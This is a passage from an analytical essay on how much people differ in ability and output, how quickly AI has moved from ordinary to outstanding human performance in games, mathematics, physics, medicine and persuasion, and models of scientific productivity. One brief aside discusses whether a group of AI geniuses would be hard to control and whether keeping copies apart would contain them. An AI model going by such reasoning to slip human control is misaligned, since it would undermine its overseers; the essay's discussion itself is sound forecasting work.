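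The ratios were small. Body temperature varied by a factor of 1.04, height by 1.28, high jump by 2.02, body weight by 2.44 and speed at sorting cards by 2.50. One of the largest, 3.81, came from a difficult learning task. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually suppose, which would fit Yudkowsky's chart well.

The physical ratios are sound, but the mental ones depend on the test. In a review of the book, William Stephenson cited an intelligence test that about 400 applicants to University College London took each year. People near the two ends scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight, and Stephenson thought he could raise it into the hundreds. Each question had a time limit, so the slowest candidates rarely finished any, while the quickest got 400 or more right in two hours. A longer test would raise the quick candidates' scores but not the slow ones'. Galton's thirty-twofold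 gap between Cambridge mathematicians has the same weakness.

Wechsler also reported a ratio of 2.30 for IQ itself, but that number means little because it depends on the average and standard deviation chosen for the scale. The second-highest and second-lowest people in a thousand are roughly 2.9 standard deviations from the average. On the modern IQ scale they would score about 143 and 57, a ratio of 2.5. On a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 788 and 212, a ratio of 3.7.

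Wechsler based the calculation on his idea of ability as a capacity, which he compared to the volume of a skull or the amount of air a person can breathe in. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer calls Wechsler's chapter a turning point in the history of intelligence testing but disagrees with its conclusion. The comparison does seem to fail on the most important point, because air is measured in litres and intelligence has no such unit.

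Wechsler held that a genius differs very little in capacity from a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast one in what they produce. If he was right, a study of output could find a much larger gap between two people than a study of their abilities would.

### Output at work

A worker can produce nothing, so output has a true zero, and one worker's output can be expressed as a multiple of another's. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, compared how much workers' output varies in jobs of different complexity, meaning how much information the work requires people to process. Output varied more in more complex jobs. Its standard deviation was about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Sales jobs, which they treated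 separately, had considerably larger spreads.

If output follows a normal curve, these figures give the multiple for a worker at any rank:

Output relative to the average = 1 + (standard deviations above average × spread)

In a complex job, a worker three standard deviations above the average would produce about 2.4 times the average output, since each standard deviation adds 48% of the average (1 + 3 × 0.48). Roughly one worker in 740 is that good. In a simple job, a worker of the same rank would produce only about 1.6 times the average.

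The three standard deviations here are in output, not IQ. Someone three standard deviations above average in IQ will usually be closer to average in output, because output also depends on other things. If the correlation between the two were 0.5, for example, such people would on average be one and a half standard deviations above the mean in output, and would produce about 1.7 times as much as the average worker. Forecasters who assume that a rare test score means equally rare output will overestimate how much such people produce.

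The normal curve also gives odd results at the bottom. With a spread of 48%, output falls to zero at about 2.1 standard deviations below the average, so about one worker in fifty would have negative output. A careless engineer can have negative output by making more work for colleagues than he or she does, but the result is still a reason to doubt the curve's shape at its ends.

### The tenfold programmer

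Software developers often say that a great programmer is ten times as productive as an ordinary one. The claim is usually traced to a 1968 experiment by Harold Sackman and two colleagues, in which the slowest of twelve experienced programmers took up to 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. Critics have objected that the programmers did not all use the same language, and that some had direct access to the computer while others had to wait for their results.

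A simpler problem is that the experiment compared the best with the worst, while the popular claim compares the best with the ordinary, and the two ratios can be very different. In a group of twelve people drawn from a normal curve, the best and worst are typically about 1.6 standard deviations from the average. With the 48% spread that Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs, the best of the twelve would produce about 1.8 times the average and the worst about 0.2 times, so the best would produce about eight times as much as the worst.

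A tenfold gap between the best and worst of a small group is therefore compatible with the modest figures for complex work. This experiment does not support the much bolder claim of a tenfold gap between the best and the average. That claim could still be true of some programmers, since a single debugging task doesn't measure the value of choosing the right program to write, or of writing one that needs little debugging.

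### What a heavy tail does to the answer

The figure of 2.4 depends on a normal curve, but O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued in *The Best and the Rest* that performance doesn't follow one. They examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law fit the data better than a normal curve in 186 of them. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few cases account for a large share of the total.

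O'Boyle and Aguinis's largest study counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the five leading journals of each of 54 fields over nine and a half years. The average was just under two articles. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers were below the average, and since everyone in the sample had at least one article, the median researcher had exactly one. Researchers at the percentiles that lie one, two and three standard deviations above the mean on a normal curve had 2, 7 and 25 more articles than the median. If articles had followed a normal curve with the same first gap, the numbers would have been 2, 4 and 6.

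The table compares these researchers with two calculated curves, one normal and one lognormal, both with the 48% spread for complex jobs. A lognormal curve is lopsided and arises when many influences on output multiply one another instead of adding up. Every figure in the table is a multiple of the average.

| Rank | Normal curve | Lognormal curve | Articles in leading journals |
|---|---|---|---|
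| One person in 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| One person in 44 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| One person in 740 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

At one person in six, the three columns almost agree, so they would be hard to distinguish in a study of ordinary good workers. At one in 740, switching from the normal to the lognormal curve, with the same average and spread, raises estimated output from 2.4 to 3.5 times the average. At one in a million, the same switch raises it from about 3.3 to about 7.9 times the average. Anyone who estimates the output of the very best people from the spread among ordinary ones has to assume a shape for the curve, and that assumption may affect the estimate more than the data do.

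The size of the gap also depends on whether exceptional people are compared with the average or the median. The researcher at one in 740 had 13.5 times the average number of articles but 26 times the median, because the most productive people pull the average up. The average and the median are the same on a normal curve, so it's easy to forget the difference.

### Is the heavy tail real?

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results may come from how performance was measured. They set seven conditions for a fair test. A measure should reflect people's behaviour, combine many instances of it, include all performers and all levels of performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and be free of distortion by people's motives. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, measures that broke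 one or more of these conditions tended to produce very lopsided distributions, while those that came closer to meeting them fitted a normal curve better.

Height shows how a measure can create a heavy tail. Suppose we scored men only on their centimetres above 190. A man of 200 centimetres would score ten times as high as a man of 191, although he is only about 5% taller. A count of articles in the five best journals is similar, because it leaves out everything a researcher publishes elsewhere. It also puts a student who helped with one article and then left research in the same group as the head of a large laboratory.

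Time spent in the job is another possible cause of the heavy tails. O'Boyle and Aguinis found them in bad performance as well as good, including fielding errors in baseball and yellow cards in football. They noticed that the top performers in one study were often among the worst offenders in the other, and wondered whether managers were afraid to reprimand them. But a footballer with a long career has more chances both to score and to be booked. They checked for this by looking at individual teams within one season, and the power law still fit better for 84 of 94 teams on good performance and 52 of 67 on bad. The 94 teams were small, though, with 9 to 30 athletes each.

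They also gave a good reason to doubt the bell curve, since the way performance is measured can hide a heavy tail as well as create one. Much of the older evidence came from supervisors' ratings, and employers often told supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve or corrected the ratings afterwards. Assembly lines, quotas and pressure from colleagues can also hold back the best workers. Among politicians, for whom the measure was often just whether they won an election, the normal curve fitted better in 11 of 42 samples.

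Part of the disagreement is about what performance means. Beck, Beatty and Sackett wanted to measure how people behave at work, while O'Boyle and Aguinis mostly counted results. Both could be right if people's behaviour is roughly normally distributed and their results are not. This would fit Wechsler's view that small differences in capacity can lead to large differences in output.

Aguinis later revised the claim about power laws. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven kinds of distribution on 229 samples and found that an exponential tail best described 75% of them. This is still lopsided but much less extreme than a pure power law. On a simple exponential curve, a person at the one-in-740 level produces 6.6 times the average. In one of the paper's illustrations of a pure power law, the top tenth of performers produce 99.5% of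 everything. Actual research output was far less concentrated in the 2012 data, where the top 1% of researchers produced 10% of the articles and the top 5% produced 26%.

Joo and colleagues connect each distribution shape with a different way of getting ahead. An exponential tail suggests that some people add to their output at a faster steady rate than others. A lognormal suggests that success leads to more success, as when a well-received first film brings a director a larger budget for the next. A pure power law suggests sudden, unpredictable jumps. Someone who copied a great performer's abilities to reproduce their results would therefore keep the faster rate of work, but wouldn't automatically get the larger budget or the lucky jump.

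It is often impossible to tell from the data which shape is right, so 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) recommends asking instead what share of the total comes from the top 1% or 10%. That share varies widely. Daniel (2021) reports that the top 1% may produce as much as 80% of the total in some fields, and that 0.5% of the companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of their combined market value.

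Such figures describe performance after the fact, which Daniel separates from performance that someone could have predicted beforehand. Lottery winnings, for example, are extremely heavy-tailed, yet the winner has no more skill than anyone else. Start-ups depend partly on skill, but luck and timing also affect which of them become enormous, so the founders of the most valuable company are probably much closer to other founders in ability than in wealth.

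### Does ability stop mattering above a threshold?

According to the popular threshold hypothesis, more intelligence brings more achievement only up to a point, after which other qualities decide who succeeds. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams says in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* that people usually put that point at an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* notes that the high-scoring children in Terman's study did well but none became Nobel laureates, a result some cite in support of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were true, forecasters would have a reason to expect little from an AI whose only advantage over clever people was greater intelligence.

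The best evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Stanley and his successors looked for children who were already in about the top 3% on a school test and gave them the SAT, an American university entrance test designed for students four or five years older. Nearly all such children score near the maximum on ordinary school tests, but their SAT scores spread out. About one child in 200 could score 500 on the mathematics section before the age of 13, and about one in 10,000 could score 700.

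The study has followed more than 5,000 people into adulthood. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, report that 30% of those who scored at least 500 on either section earned a doctorate, counting law and medical degrees, as did 50% of those who scored at least 700. The rate in the American population was about 1%.

Testing the threshold hypothesis requires comparisons within this very able group. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) divided more than 2,300 people, all in the top 1% of ability, into four equal groups by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, members of the highest group were more likely than members of the lowest to have rare accomplishments such as a doctorate, a scientific publication or a high income. In the highest group, 13.2% held a patent, compared with 4.8% in the lowest. Both rates are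 far above the general population's rate of about 1%, but they should have been about equal if ability stopped mattering at 120.

Lubinski and Benbow think earlier researchers saw a threshold because their studies could not have detected anything else. The able and the exceptionally able get the same score if a test is too easy, and both succeed if the measure of success is too easy, such as a university degree. A fair study also needs a large sample and enough years for people to become experts. Terman's study ran long enough, but Nobel Prizes are too rare to serve as its measure of success.

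In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether better education could explain the results, since higher scorers may get into better universities. They grouped 1,586 people in the top 1% by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within every group, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern also holds after accounting for the university's standing.

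Another version of the threshold hypothesis concerns creativity as psychologists test it, and the evidence on it is less consistent. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* found almost as many different thresholds as studies. The studies used different tests and statistical methods, so their disagreement does not prove that there is no threshold, but it does mean that an IQ of 120 is not an established one.

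### Selection, opportunity and success

Stanley set up the precocious-youth study to help clever children as well as to study them, and it offered summer courses in which a child could finish a year of school chemistry in three weeks. A reader of Stewart-Williams relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one of the study's papers had skipped grades or had other accelerated schooling. Their success may owe a good deal to this help, so the study doesn't show how clever children do without it.

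The objection is stronger against the comparison with the general population than against the comparisons within the top 1%. Within the top 1%, help that nearly everyone received cannot by itself explain why the highest scorers did better than the rest. But the highest scorers probably received more help and made better use of it, which could explain the difference. Children who scored 700 could learn at least twice as much in a three-week course as children who scored 500. A high score may also have changed how parents and teachers treated a child. Scores were not assigned at random, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of ability from those of the opportunities that a high score brought.

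The children in the study were also an unusual sample. Most of the earliest group came from Maryland, many from around Baltimore, and children could enter only if their school took part. Nature (2016) reports critics' concern that talent searches and standardised tests overlook able children, especially in poor and rural districts. Dona Matthews, a developmental psychologist, worries about "the many kids who are missed by these tests". The study cannot show what the missed children would have achieved. Little comparable research has been done independently. Lubinski and Benbow, who have directed the study for decades, co-wrote most of the papers against the threshold hypothesis, including *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*.

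The study also counts as success achievements that are far more common than genius. A minor patent counts the same as a patent on the transistor would. Most of the exceptionally able participants did not achieve even this much. Lubinski and Benbow report that among the 320 who had scored in the top one in 10,000, 15% had a patent, 24% had a peer-reviewed publication and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. These rates are still many times higher than in the general population.

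The results therefore count against the assumption that extra intelligence is useless above the level of a bright graduate, but they give much less indication of how useful it is. The study shows how the chance of a patent rises with ability. A chance of 13.2% against 4.8% doesn't mean that one group is almost three times as able as the other, or that its inventions are worth three times as much. Because all the participants were human, the study also can't show whether the rise continues beyond the human range.

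## How quickly does AI pass from ordinary to outstanding human performance?

Tests of people can't show how fast AI will cross the human range, the distance between weak and outstanding human performance on a task. Some forecasters expect AI to cross it very quickly because human brains are similar to one another. Others look at how long AI took on tasks where it has already overtaken people, which ranges from about half a century in chess to a little over two years in competition mathematics.

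### The argument from similar brains

Yudkowsky's chart puts the village idiot right beside Einstein. The argument behind it is that human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with the brains of other animals, so a weak human mind and Einstein's must differ only by a small change of design. On this argument, engineers should need little work to make that change, so an AI that matches the weak mind should match Einstein soon afterwards.

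*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that Einstein's brain need not have a better design than other people's. The smartest people may simply be "better instantiations of the same design". The essay compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. One car might crawl because its fuel tank is cracked, and a mechanic could have it racing by the evening. Someone who is building a first rocket car and has just got it to crawl may have decades of work ahead. The cars are equally slow, but they need very different amounts of work.

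AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why human brains would have many small faults. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them slowly, so the population always carries a stock of them. In a simplified form, the stock settles at this level:

Harmful mutations per person = new mutations per generation ÷ share removed per generation

Suppose each child acquires one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and selection removes 1% of these mutations from the population in each generation. The average person then carries 100 of them, and by chance most people carry between 80 and 120. People would therefore differ in intelligence whether a better brain was easy or nearly impossible to design.

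A machine usually gets worse when a random part breaks, but rarely gets better when a random part is added. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of brain-dead people, whose brains often have much the same architecture as anyone else's. Nobody would conclude from this similarity that an AI at the level of a dead person is nearly at the level of a living one.

The reply depends on separating two distances that are combined in the chart. Distance in performance is how much better one mind does than another, and distance in development effort is how much work it takes to build a machine that does as well as the better mind. AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide in performance. It notes that people with nearly identical bodies differ greatly as runners, with the fastest covering a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners take. But it draws no conclusion from this about development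 effort, so the reply removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly but gives no reason to expect a slow crossing.

The chart's long gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot is also open to doubt. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that people may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps by a factor of one and a half, and owe the rest of their advantage to language. Language let people build up knowledge over generations, and a species can acquire it only once. If so, the gap is poor evidence that minds far above ours are possible, and AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". A commenter answered that AI systems can pass on knowledge much better than people can, since a developer can copy a trained system. The author accepted that this would give AI enormous power, and that a large group of AI geniuses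 interacting freely would probably be about as hard to control as one vastly superior mind. But the author replied that developers could keep the copies apart and still get useful work from them.

### Decades in games

AI Impacts first estimated that AI took about forty years to cross the human range in chess, about twenty-five in Go and about forty in checkers. Its later pages on each game used wider ranges and better dates, and most of the estimates increased.

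Chess has the best data because the Elo rating system puts people and programs on roughly the same scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about three-quarters of the points in a long match. Beginners are rated around 800 and the average player 1,500, and Garry Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI took 49 years to cross this range, from 1957, when a machine played at about 800, to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902. AI Impacts does not count Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end, because one match doesn't establish a higher rating. The starting date is less certain because it comes from an unsourced graph.

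Chess programs also took a long time to cross the upper part of the range. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the best programs on personal computers, which went from a rating of 1,631, a little above the average player, in 1984 to beyond the best humans in 2005. Programs did not level off near the greatest human player. The top program gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when its rating was 3,558.

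Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 but reached the top only in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the highest-ranked player. The last stretch, from beating the European champion to beating Ke Jie, took AlphaGo less than two years.

The dates for checkers are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures from about 1956, when Arthur Samuel gave a television demonstration of a program that could easily beat novices. The period ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw.

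AI took about twenty years to pass from ordinary to outstanding human performance in both the video game StarCraft and limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bets. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) dates beginner-level programs to the game's release in 1998. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who ranked about thirteenth on that year's main circuit, so the StarCraft estimate doesn't extend to the very best players. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that took up AI Impacts' question, found that limit Texas hold 'em programs went from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015.

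| Task | Start of crossing | End of crossing | Years to cross | Years from first attempt to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best player | 49 | About 0 |
| Checkers | About 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the best player | About 38 | About 5 |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the best player | Over 30 | Under 19 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, high professional | About 20 | About 0 |
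| Limit poker | 1997, above average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 | Over 14 |
| Image recognition | 2012, unpractised person | 2015, practised person | 3 | About 14 |

In chess, checkers and StarCraft, programs reached beginner level almost at once and then took decades to reach champion level. If the chart were a good guide to development effort, they would instead have spent a long time below beginner level and then passed quickly through the human range.

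### Why games may mislead

Image recognition does fit the chart. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test that gives a person or program five guesses at which of a thousand categories a photograph belongs to. Five people who tried it without training were right between 74% and 89% of the time. Programs passed the middle of that group in 2012, after at least fourteen years of work on the problem. Three years later they passed the better of two people who had practised.

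That better person is a low standard for "outstanding". Nobody makes a career of sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so the best possible human score is unknown. Chess champions, by contrast, have studied since childhood. The gap between beginner and champion comes largely from practice, and it may be far wider than the gap between two people's natural ability. AI Impacts allows that general intelligence could behave differently from board games because training affects it less.

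Another difficulty is that a crossing time is in years, while the argument from similar brains is about effort. The two are related like this:

Years to cross = development effort needed ÷ development effort per year

Chess programmers of the 1960s worked in small groups on very slow computers. Even a modest gap between ordinary and outstanding play could have taken them decades to close, while a company with thousands of engineers might close a large one in a year. Most games also needed their own programs, so progress in checkers did little for Go. Today, improvements to a general language model improve its performance on many tasks at once.

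AI has crossed the range of human performance slowly in medical imaging as well as in games. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* uses a benchmark of 14 eye specialists, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 caught 88% but cleared only 84%. In 2016 Google's system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about as good as the eight specialists it was compared with. Johnson describes this as a crossing of about ten years, though the dates are twenty years apart. Either figure covers only the last part of the crossing, since the 1996 program was already close to the specialists.

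The best result in a paper may also differ from the performance of products that clinics can buy. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on photographs from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### Recent crossings in mathematics and physics

In competition mathematics, AI went from ordinary to outstanding human performance in a little over two years. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American contest for school pupils, which put it near the middle of the entrants. On the easier AMC 10 it scored 30, below the 37.5 that a blank paper would have earned, because the rules give points for unanswered questions. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems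 of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, which roughly one contestant in ten wins.

AI went from the level of an ordinary entrant in a school mathematics contest to the top tenth of the best young mathematicians in the world in two years and four months. Both comparison groups are teenagers, but even the lower group is well above the average person, since pupils who enter these contests tend to be good at mathematics. Professional mathematicians would be a harder comparison, but AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics.

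In theoretical physics the change was about as fast. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the models available in February 2025 on 57 new problems and found the research-level ones "mostly unsolved". Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in many areas of physics. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 at an average cost of under $3 each. Twenty months is a rough figure because the two sets of problems are different. But easier problems probably don't explain the improvement, since Chandra and colleagues judged theirs to be more advanced on average than those in earlier collections.

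Chandra and colleagues compared the agents with an estimate of how long physicists would need, as no physicists took the test. The estimate was that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. They had an actual time for one problem, about black holes. A physicist who had co-written the paper behind that problem took about a day to adapt the original calculation.

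When marking the answers, Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong, but they then found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, their answers matched Astra's. The best agent was at least as reliable at calculations of this kind as the specialists who set the problems, and no physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of the 50.

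Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that correctly applying a known method will solve them. Many contributors made theirs by changing the details of a calculation they had already published. A great physicist also has to decide what is worth calculating, and Chandra and colleagues thought current agents were poor at that. AI has crossed the human range in one part of a physicist's work, which doesn't mean it has done so in physics as a whole.

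### Doctors and debaters

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares its system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. The system runs several AI agents as a panel that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that it was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. The gap was smaller on cases from American emergency departments, where the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

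The doctors in Microsoft's study were generalists working alone. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. The result therefore puts the system well above an ordinary doctor on these cases, but cannot show whether it has reached the top of the human range.

An earlier version of the test had an even weaker comparison. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 American and British generalists in that test got 19.9% right, and they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The system's lead shrank in 2026 mainly because Microsoft let doctors look things up, as they do at work. Neither test shows how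 long the system took to pass from ordinary to outstanding performance, because it was already far ahead of the generalists when Microsoft first announced it.

Persuasion has the best human comparison of the three, because the people tested ranged from ordinary to outstanding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale after they discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13 to 14 points, depending on which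 experiments are included.

So the champions were closer to ordinary people than to the AI. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, which brought them to 9.7. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's skill separately, and the best was still four points behind the AI.

The AI's lead came from speed. An elite debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 almost instantly and made far more factual claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it matched the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, the advantage looks more like speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen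 from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that earlier AI systems were about as persuasive as people on average and could not match professional debaters. Those systems were tested differently, so there is no firm date for when AI began to move from ordinary to outstanding persuasion either.

### A narrow range or faster progress?

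Where both levels can be dated, the time AI takes to go from ordinary to outstanding human performance has become much shorter. The older games took between 18 and 49 years, while competition mathematics took a little over two, and research calculations in physics went from mostly unsolved to almost all solved in under two. But companies released several models between GPT-4 and the olympiad systems, and anyone who followed their scores could see the improvement, so this was not the leap that Bostrom thought might surprise observers.

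Companies have put far more money, computing power and staff into AI since 2023 than chess programmers ever had, and with enough effort per year, AI can cross even a wide range of human ability quickly. The shorter times therefore don't show that the range was narrow all along. Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI would pass quickly from ordinary to outstanding performance now looks much better than it did when AI Impacts collected its dates, but the shorter times don't strengthen his reason for it, which was that human brains are alike.

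The range of human performance varies by task, so a single line from village idiot to Einstein can't represent it. In chess, Kasparov was about 1,350 points above the average player, and by 2020 the best program was about 700 points above Kasparov. In persuasion by text, elite debaters were 3.6 points above ordinary people, and the AI was at least 4.6 points above the debaters. Relative to the AI's lead, the human range is wider in chess, which rewards a lifetime of study, than in text persuasion, where typing speed limits how much people can say.

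A forecaster who sees AI reach ordinary human level on a task with checkable answers should now expect it to match outstanding people within a few years, and perhaps sooner. But recent examples overrepresent fast progress, because the slower cases haven't finished. If AI reached ordinary level on a task in 2023, we can know by late 2026 how long it took to reach outstanding level only if it took less than four years. AI Impacts gave handling objects as an example of a slow case, where it thought robots were still in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range.

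## How much of scientific progress depends on exceptional individuals?

AI that can match outstanding researchers will speed up science a great deal if a shortage of such researchers is what limits it. The folk picture of genius implies that it is, because in that picture a few great minds make the discoveries and everyone else fills in the details. A small minority of scientists write a large share of the papers, which seems to support this view. But even a very prolific scientist is replaceable if someone else would have made the same discoveries a year or two later.

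### A few people write most of the papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of several thousand chemists and physicists. The counts roughly followed a simple rule, which people now call Lotka's law:

Authors with n papers = authors with one paper ÷ n²

Under Lotka's law, if 600 people in a field have written one paper, about 150 have written two and only six have written ten. This implies that about 61% of authors publish once and about 6% publish ten or more papers.

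Lotka's law, a power law, fits the most productive authors poorly. In a 1970 paper, the physicist Clarence Zener showed that Lotka's data for these authors depart from the straight line that a power law gives on a log-log graph. He tried a lognormal curve instead. He also counted only the papers after each author's first, because Lotka's data included only people who had published at least one.

William Shockley, whom Terman's assistants had turned away as a child, avoided that problem in 1957 by studying everyone at certain large laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reports that in a typical laboratory, more than a third of the professional staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers.

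### Small advantages that multiply

Shockley wanted to know how such large gaps could arise among people who had all passed the same hiring process. He suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist in making the changes the journal wants. Failure at any one of them means no paper, so the chances multiply:

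Rate of publishing ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Each p is the researcher's chance of clearing one hurdle. A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at just one hurdle publishes 1.5 times as much, but one who is 50% better at all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). The essay *Leaky Pipelines* notes that this multiplication also explains the lognormal shape of the data.

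Under Shockley's explanation, a researcher can be exceptionally productive without an extraordinary gift. Suppose that a person one standard deviation above the median at a hurdle is about 22% better at it, and that being good at one hurdle doesn't make anyone better at another. A researcher three standard deviations above the median in output would then publish about 5.5 times as much as the median researcher, but could do so by being only 24% better at each hurdle, which is barely more than one standard deviation. An interviewer who tested any single skill would find the researcher quite good at it, but couldn't tell how productive they were overall.

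Researchers who publish a lot are rare because they need several strengths at once. If the eight skills in William Shockley's model are unrelated, only one researcher in 256 is above the median at all of them. One weak skill can also sharply reduce a researcher's output. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the ecology blog Dynamic Ecology, points out that a researcher who is excellent at ideas and hopeless at writing will publish very little. A reader replied that collaborators can fill the gap, so the model also helps researchers decide whom to work with.

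If each p really is a chance of success, the hurdles also limit how far a researcher can exceed the average. Nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100% of the time, so a researcher can be 50% better at one only if the average researcher clears it two-thirds of the time or less. If the average is exactly two-thirds at every hurdle, a perfect researcher produces 26 times as many papers as the average one from the same number of attempts. To do better than that, a superhuman researcher would have to make more attempts or attempt more important things.

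We cannot tell from Shockley's figures whether his explanation is right. Several readers of the post preferred the other explanation for a lognormal curve, that success leads to more success. This could produce large gaps even among people who start with the same ability.

### Ability and luck in a scientific career

A count of papers doesn't measure their importance, so Sinatra, Wang and colleagues used citations to measure impact in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They followed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years.

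Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists with long careers published their most-cited paper in the first half, but that was because they published more papers then. When the researchers kept the publication dates and shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same. This counts against the belief that genius peaks in youth.

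Chance could not explain everything, because some physicists wrote highly cited papers again and again. Sinatra and colleagues proposed a model with two factors:

c₁₀ = Q × p

Here c₁₀ is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, and p is the potential of the project, which each scientist draws at random from the same distribution. Q is specific to each scientist and stays constant throughout their career. A scientist with a Q of 10 who draws a project with a potential of 5 gets 50 citations, while one with a Q of 2 gets 10 from the same project.

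The luck factor, p, and the personal factor, Q, both follow lognormal distributions, and the variance of their logarithms is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q. Luck therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between papers on a logarithmic scale. The personal factor still makes a large difference for exceptional physicists. One who is three standard deviations above the median has a Q of about 10, against a median of about 2.5, so their typical paper gets about four times as many citations as the median physicist's.

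The gap is much wider for important papers. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper with 200 or more citations in its first ten years. According to the model, about one in 64 papers by a physicist with a Q of 10 should reach that level, compared with one in 5,700 by a median physicist. The same modest difference in Q therefore makes one exceptional scientist worth about four ordinary ones if we count typical papers, and about ninety if we count rare ones.

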